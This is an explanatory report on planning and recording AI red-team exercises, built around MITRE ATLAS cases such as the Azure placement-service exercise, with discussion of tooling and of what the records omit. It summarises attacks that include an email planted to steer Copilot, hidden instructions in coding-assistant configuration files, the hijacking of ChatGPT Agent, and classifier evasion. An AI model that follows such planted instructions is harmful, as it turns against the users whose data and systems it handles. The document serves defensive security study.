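MITRE suggests starting with the whole system: its purpose, users and sensitive data, the services it connects to and the points where a person makes a decision. The team then uses ATLAS techniques to work out how an attacker could cause harm, and ranks the possibilities by likelihood and severity. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, similarly advise conventional red teams to estimate beforehand how much each AI asset is worth to its owner and how likely attackers are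 to exploit it.

It is hard to estimate how likely each attack is. Suppose a cloud provider thinks that an outage caused through its placement model would cost $3 million, and a theft of customer data $1 million. If it puts the yearly chances at 1% and 10%, the expected losses are $30,000 and $100,000, and the red team should go after the data. If the chance of the outage is really 5%, its expected loss is $150,000, and the team should attack the model. The provider can find plenty of evidence on data theft, but ATLAS contains no real outage of this kind, so the provider has no good way to tell 1% from 5%. It may reasonably test the rarer attack anyway, because an exercise is partly meant to find out how hard an attack is.

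MITRE also wants the team to define success in advance, with separate measures for the effect on the model and the effect on the wider system. In the invented scheduling example, the model's error was 7 cores per hostile container, and the effect on the system was that the neighbours slowed to 71% of their normal speed. Anderson's account doesn't make clear whether the Azure exercise slowed anybody's software. Microsoft's team would also have had to report that if it had agreed on both measures beforehand.

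### Choosing the starting access

The published exercises started with very different levels of access. Microsoft's team had a login to the Azure service, while Zenity needed only the email address of somebody who used Copilot. CAISI's team had learned how ChatGPT Agent worked by using early access that an ordinary attacker would not have had. More access saves the team time but makes the result easier for the system's owner to dismiss.

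An assumed breach is a fair way to test what happens after a break-in, but a vendor may not consider itself responsible for anything that happens after that point. Researchers at Lumia Security ran into this problem after extracting login tokens, which would let an attacker impersonate the user, from the memory of the desktop applications for Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. According to MITRE, Anthropic closed the report as "informational" because the attack was local, meaning that the attacker must already have access to the user's computer. Microsoft replied that the attack did not bypass a security boundary and so did not qualify for a CVE number. OpenAI said it was up to Microsoft to patch the behaviour.

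A team can partly avoid this argument by repeating the attack with different levels of access. Kaspersky's researchers compared an attack that had full access to the neural network with one that had access only to the feature extractor. The two worked about equally well, which suggests that the company could not rely on keeping the network secret.

### Protecting customers

Before an exercise, the red team and the owner agree on rules of engagement. MITRE's list covers the systems, accounts, data and techniques the team may use, testing hours, limits on resources, the handling of evidence, and when the team must stop or call somebody. Sinha and colleagues add legal protection for the testers and a timetable for fixing and publishing what they find.

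These rules matter especially in a shared cloud service, where a test can harm people who did not agree to it. The invented host described earlier had 40 cores and six ordinary containers that each used 4. Suppose a team adds hostile containers one at a time, lets them use processor time but hardly any memory, and must stop before any ordinary container falls below 90% of its normal speed. If the host shares processor time equally, the first four hostile containers cause no slowdown. The fifth leaves each ordinary container with 40/11 ≈ 3.64 cores, or 91% of its normal speed. A sixth would leave 3.33 cores, or 83%, so the team has to stop at five. It has then shown a real overload while slowing the ordinary containers by 9%, compared with 29% in the full attack with eight hostile containers.

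The neighbours would still lose something, so it would be better to reserve a host and fill it with the team's own test containers. MITRE recommends an isolated environment for any test that could destroy something, invade privacy or cost a lot. The team would learn how the real host divides its resources without affecting a customer. Anderson's replica of the model could not show how the host does this.

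An evasion test on a live classifier is usually safer, because a wrong label on the team's own picture harms nobody as long as the label doesn't trigger anything further. A test payment that gets past a fraud model, however, may move real money. In 2021 Microsoft described replaying known attacks against its own production AI services to look for weaknesses, according to *Counterfit*, a Help Net Security article about a Microsoft testing tool.

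Testing on a copy avoids these risks but provides incomplete evidence. In an exercise that MITRE dates to 2020, Palo Alto Networks trained a model to recognise the web traffic that criminals use to control malware. The team used about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious packet headers, the technical information at the start of a message. The model caught about 99% of the malicious traffic and raised a false alarm on about 0.01% of the harmless traffic. The team then removed header fields that malware seldom needs, and the model classified the altered traffic as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

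The summary describes an attack on a model the team built to resemble its production model. But the last step is an "online evasion" of "the ML-based spyware detection model", which could mean the company's real detector. The results are good evidence about the copy, but a reader cannot tell whether the real detector failed.

### Who is on the team

Sinha and colleagues recommend either a conventional red team with extra AI expertise or an AI red team with extra security expertise. Microsoft used the first arrangement in 2020, when Anderson joined experienced Azure red teamers. It later had people such as Will Pearce who could do both jobs.

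Several groups at Microsoft now do this kind of work. The AI Red Team moved on to generative products and agents, and the Defender security researchers ran the Semantic Kernel and Claude Code exercises that MITRE added to ATLAS in mid-2026. ATLAS does not show how the two groups divide the work.

MITRE recommends using both people and automated tools. Software can generate many variations of an input, replay a sequence of attacks and evaluate the responses, while people design attacks for a particular system and follow up on anything unexpected. In the Azure exercise, people were needed to recognize that the training data was worth taking.

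The team should record each action, the system's response and any departure from the plan. Afterwards it has to remove test accounts, altered data, installed software and "persistent instructions". Persistent instructions are new to anyone used to conventional exercises. For example, the email Zenity planted would have kept influencing Copilot's answers whenever Copilot retrieved it, until somebody deleted it.

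### Counterfit and Arsenal

Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021 as an open-source tool for testing the security of AI systems. It started as a collection of scripts for attacking individual models, which Microsoft turned into a program that could attack many. The project page, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, calls it a "generic automation layer", meaning that it puts several existing collections of attacks, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, TextAttack and AugLy, behind one set of commands. Testers can try different attacks without learning a new program for each.

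Counterfit covers only the attack on the model. CALDERA, a platform from MITRE, automates conventional intrusions by running a chosen sequence of an intruder's steps, called an adversary profile. In March 2023, MITRE (2023) announced Arsenal, a plug-in developed with Microsoft that lets CALDERA run Counterfit's attacks as part of such a sequence. Charles Clancy of MITRE said that other automated tools were better suited to studying particular weaknesses in a machine-learning system than to studying the threats it would face inside a company's network. MITRE also said that security staff could use Arsenal without a deep background in machine learning.

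The project's documentation, MITRE's *ARSENAL*, shows how conventional intrusion and attacks on models can be combined. One component scans the target for services that are reachable over the network, and Counterfit supplies the attacks on models. Other components let the team build a practice target, with a server that runs a model and an object store that imitates the victim's storage. A team could use these tools to rehearse much of an operation like the one on Azure. But the announcement described only a limited number of adversary profiles, and someone still has to work out what a particular company's model decides and why fooling it would matter.

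Neither Counterfit nor Arsenal appears to be actively maintained. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked Counterfit in March 2025, the code had last changed on 4 October 2023. When it checked Arsenal in November 2024, the last change was from 7 August 2023, only five months after MITRE and Microsoft announced plans to keep adding techniques. Neither project was marked as archived, so the owners may have resumed work since.

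MITRE lists Arsenal among the CALDERA plug-ins that are ready to use but that the CALDERA team does not maintain. MITRE also lists Counterfit as a required dependency of Arsenal, so if Counterfit stops working with newer software, Arsenal's attacks on models will stop working too.

Microsoft (2024) wrote that Counterfit was still valuable for traditional machine learning but did not meet its needs for generative AI, where the underlying principles and possible attacks differ. It therefore built a new tool, PyRIT, to automate routine red-team tasks and point testers to areas that need a closer look. Ecosyste.ms lists a change to PyRIT's code on 3 September 2025, nearly two years after the last recorded change to Counterfit.

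A team that wants to repeat the Azure exercise may therefore have to update an old tool or use the underlying attack libraries directly. Sinha and colleagues similarly complain that open tools for AI red teams are mostly research code that nobody regularly maintains. Conventional testers, by contrast, can use Kali Linux and Metasploit, which bring together many well-maintained tools.

### What an ATLAS record contains

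An ATLAS case has a short header and a list of steps. The header for the Azure exercise is as follows.

| Field | AML.CS0010 |
|---|---|
| Name | Microsoft Azure Service Disruption |
| Type | Exercise |
| Actor | Microsoft AI Red Team |
| Target | Internal Microsoft Azure Service |
| Date | 1 January 2020, accurate to the year |
| References | None |
| Created | 23 October 2020 |
| Last modified | 14 March 2025 |

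The record gives a modification date but doesn't list the changes, so a reader would not know that the summary, which now mentions exfiltrating data, once mentioned executing code. Incident records usually have a "reporter" field that names whoever made the case public, but exercise records don't, and the actor is often the only source for an exercise.

Each step has a number, a technique, a tactic, a sentence of description and a link to the next step.

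| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Open Technical Databases | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | Valid Accounts | Initial Access |
| 3 | AI Artifact Collection | Collection |
| 4 | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Exfiltration |
| 5 | White-Box Optimization | AI Attack Staging |
| 6 | AI Model Inference API Access | AI Model Access |
| 7 | Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging |
| 8 | Evade AI Model | Impact |

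The tactic shows the purpose of a step, which the technique alone does not. The Azure record lists "Evade AI Model" under Impact because the team meant to cause damage by fooling the model. In Kaspersky's exercise the same technique comes under Defense Evasion because the attacker wanted to get malware past a defense. So although no technique in the Azure record covers the outage, the last tactic at least indicates that the evasion was meant to do harm. The record links the steps in order but doesn't give their duration, so a reader can't tell whether the team had access for an hour or a month.

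In the 2026.07 release, MITRE labels 50 of the 68 cases as exercises and 18 as incidents. This does not mean that exercises are more common than real attacks, because researchers want to publish their results and victims often don't.

MITRE's label "exercise" also covers more than authorised tests. The named actor and target clearly belong to the same company in only six of the 50 exercises, and the format has no field for the owner's consent. In one case, a researcher published a poisoned add-on for an AI assistant, and sixteen strangers downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The researcher used the access only to warn them. In another, a researcher created fake company accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and employees of the real companies joined and uploaded private models. MITRE calls both cases exercises, but it calls a researcher's entry into Clearview AI's code repository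 an incident, although that researcher was also an outsider looking for weaknesses.

### The AVID entry for the same exercise

AVID published its entry for the Azure exercise, AVID-2023-V010, on 31 March 2023. The entry repeats MITRE's summary and adds AVID's own categories: the risk domain Security, the deployment stage of the system's life, and the more specific labels Software Vulnerability, Information Leak and Adversarial Example.

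The labels let a reader find the Azure exercise by type of weakness, such as leaks, without knowing which ATLAS techniques are relevant. Two labels fit well, since the team read training data and crafted inputs to fool a model. "Software Vulnerability" is doubtful, because neither MITRE nor Anderson mentions a programming flaw. "Deployment" fits the final attack, but in Anderson's account much of the trouble came from the data collected to train the model. No label covers the outage, and the field for the system's developer is blank.

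### What the records leave out

ATLAS has no fields for the success rate, the number of queries, the defenders' reaction or the fix. Some contributors put these in the summary or the steps. For example, the record of another Palo Alto Networks exercise gives results for a detector of web addresses that malware generates automatically. The detector had caught more than 70% of the addresses from each of 16 malware families, and inserting one string into each address reduced this to below 25% for every family. The table covers the thirteen ATLAS exercises from earlier sections. The last five rows follow MITRE's summaries.

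| Case | Target | Success rate | Number of queries | Whether defenders noticed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS0008 | Proofpoint's email filter | No | "Many" emails | No | No |
| CS0010 | Azure placement service | No | No | No | No |
| CS0011 | Microsoft's edge product | No | No | No | No |
| CS0012 | Face identification service | No | No | No | No |
| CS0014 | Kaspersky's malware detector | "Most" altered files | No | No | No |
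| CS0026 | Copilot, false bank details | No | No | No | Vendor's reply, no specific fix |
| CS0028 | Container registries | No | No | No | No |
| CS0033 | Face check in a mobile app | No | No | No | No |
| CS0037 | Agent in Copilot Studio | No | No | No | Yes |
| CS0058 | Google Photos app | No | No | No | No |
| CS0059 | Copilot, EchoLeak | No | No | No | Yes |
| CS0062 | Semantic Kernel | No | No | No | Yes |
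| CS0067 | Claude Code GitHub Action | No | No | No | Yes, with date and method |

Some of the facts missing from the ATLAS record are available elsewhere. Kaspersky published its evasion rates, Proofpoint told its customers which setting to change, and Anderson recommended fixes for services like the one in Azure. Someone who reads only the ATLAS record may think that nobody measured or repaired anything.

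#### Success rates

Readers need an attack's success rate to judge whether it is reliable or just got lucky, and to compare it with other attacks on the same service. They also need the number of attempts. OpenAI's figure of about 50% for CAISI's attack could rest on few attempts or many. If the team succeeded in 5 of 10 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, it narrows to about 40% to 60%.

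MITRE advises teams to document unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, but none of the 50 exercise summaries in its catalogue describes an exercise that failed. Readers can therefore use the catalogue to learn that an attack is possible, but not to estimate how often such attacks work. If a hundred teams attacked similar services and only the ten that succeeded published their results, the catalogue would contain just those ten exercises.

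#### Queries

A report should give the number of queries an attack used, because it indicates how much work the attack takes and how easy it is to spot. Suppose a service investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 queries in a day. The earlier query loop that turned a cat into a dog in about 104 queries would not trigger an investigation. A label-only attack that needed 10,000 queries could avoid one by taking ten days from one account, or one day from ten accounts. Owners of similar services need the number to judge whether a limit on queries would help. The report should also count queries to the real service separately from queries to a copy, because the defender cannot see queries to the copy.

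#### Detection

None of the thirteen records shows whether security staff noticed the attack. MITRE writes that iProov's team managed to "evade detection", but this probably refers to the app's identity check, not to anyone watching for fraud. The defenders may have missed the attack, seen it and done nothing, or known about it from the start, so the reader can't tell whether better monitoring would have helped.

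This omission is serious in a combined exercise, because the defenders' best chance is to catch the intrusion in time. If copying a model takes twenty minutes and the security team needs three hours to act on an alarm, the attacker will have the model before the team responds, even though the alarm worked.

#### Fixes

If a record omits the fix, the reader does not know whether the weakness remains or which defence worked. The owner may also have refused to treat the finding as a flaw. Pillar Security's researchers used invisible characters to hide malicious instructions in files that configure AI coding assistants. According to MITRE, the maker of Cursor, one such assistant, replied that users were responsible for the risk, while GitHub began to warn users when a file contains hidden text. Readers need both responses to know which users still have to check their files.

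Repairs described as "fixes" can differ in how much they block. Anthropic's repair to Claude Code closes one route whatever the attacker writes, while Microsoft's repair to Copilot Studio may have stopped only the prompts that Zenity used. MITRE therefore advises owners to assign each finding to somebody, track the repair and retest the corrected system. It also suggests turning confirmed failures into automatic tests, so that they don't return unnoticed in a later version of the model.

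Companies have reason to leave out exact figures and details of a defence, which can help the next attacker. But that reason weakens once the owner has repaired the service, and a success rate or repair date reveals very little. Secrecy is therefore hard to accept as a justification for most of the blank cells in the table. Part of the explanation is probably that companies had no place to put the information.

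### A branch of cybersecurity or something wider

Sinha and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that organisations should treat AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. To support this, they reviewed 69 published papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none covered the planning stage, scanning, the analysis of ordinary vulnerabilities or the exploitation of conventional flaws.

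The literature is sharply divided between conventional intrusion and attacks on machine-learning models, but this is weaker evidence of a division in practice. Microsoft's 2020 exercise combined both kinds of attack, and few academic papers describe such operations. Academic papers also tend to isolate one problem, whereas a company's red team has more reason to examine the whole system.

A better argument is that attackers do not care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the ordinary software, so a team that tests only one imitates them poorly. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent supports this, because two software flaws that had seemed useless became serious once the team also hijacked the agent. Sinha and colleagues add that separately safe components can be unsafe together, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Anderson's sanity checks are one such control.

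Sinha and colleagues also argue that cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, established ways of disclosing flaws, and shared tools, and that extending these to machine-learning models would take less work than inventing new ones. In one case, researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination on disclosure might have prevented this.

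Sinha and colleagues describe an opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from software. Its supporters want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them, and they worry that a structure borrowed from cybersecurity would hold back a fast-changing field. Their strongest point is that many model weaknesses have no patch. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity already has such problems, including Spectre, a class of processor flaws, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers block the specific attacks they can and use other safeguards against the rest.

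One proposal is to treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. CVE-2019-20634 suggests that this can work, since Proofpoint's leak of scores received a CVE number while the general weakness of trained classifiers did not.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red-teaming is a broad exercise in critical thinking that should begin before a product is finished. They trace it to the war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and to later military units whose job was to challenge agreed plans.

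One proposal divides red-teaming into two levels. Micro-level red-teaming tests the model, while macro-level red-teaming follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Policy experts, ethicists, lawyers and subject specialists join the engineers to find out what the organisation did or neglected to do that could lead to failure.

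Majumdar and colleagues agree with Sinha and colleagues that AI red teams concentrate on models and neglect the systems around them, and that those teams should learn from cybersecurity. Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists or virologists when an exercise covers harms that security staff cannot judge. The two papers differ mainly on whether an exercise needs an attacker and whether it can begin before there is anything to attack.

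The Azure service shows the value of both approaches. A design-stage discussion of what would happen if the model badly underestimated a customer's needs might have led to a fixed limit on promised cores, with no login or replica required. Somebody had to log in to discover that anyone could read the training data. The same discussion would probably have missed this, because people tend to describe permissions as they believe them to be.

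The cybersecurity approach seems to fit combined exercises better, because these have an attacker, a target and access to control. It is much less useful for a case like Microsoft's test of an image generator for gender stereotypes, where there is no intrusion to simulate. The wider approach covers such harms but has no obvious stopping point. Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies, but they insist on ranking the findings, making repairs and checking that a repair causes no new problem. They warn that an exercise without these steps is only a performance.

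The cybersecurity approach also has a weakness, because it can exclude attacks not yet recorded in practice. Sinha and colleagues want teams to use threat intelligence to copy what real attackers are likely to do. A team applying this rule strictly would have kept the login and the copied data in Microsoft's exercise but removed the evasion examples, since ATLAS still has no record of a real attacker preparing them on a copy of a model. Sinha and colleagues do allow speculative attacks, especially in research, as long as the team grounds its assumptions in reality and sticks to them.
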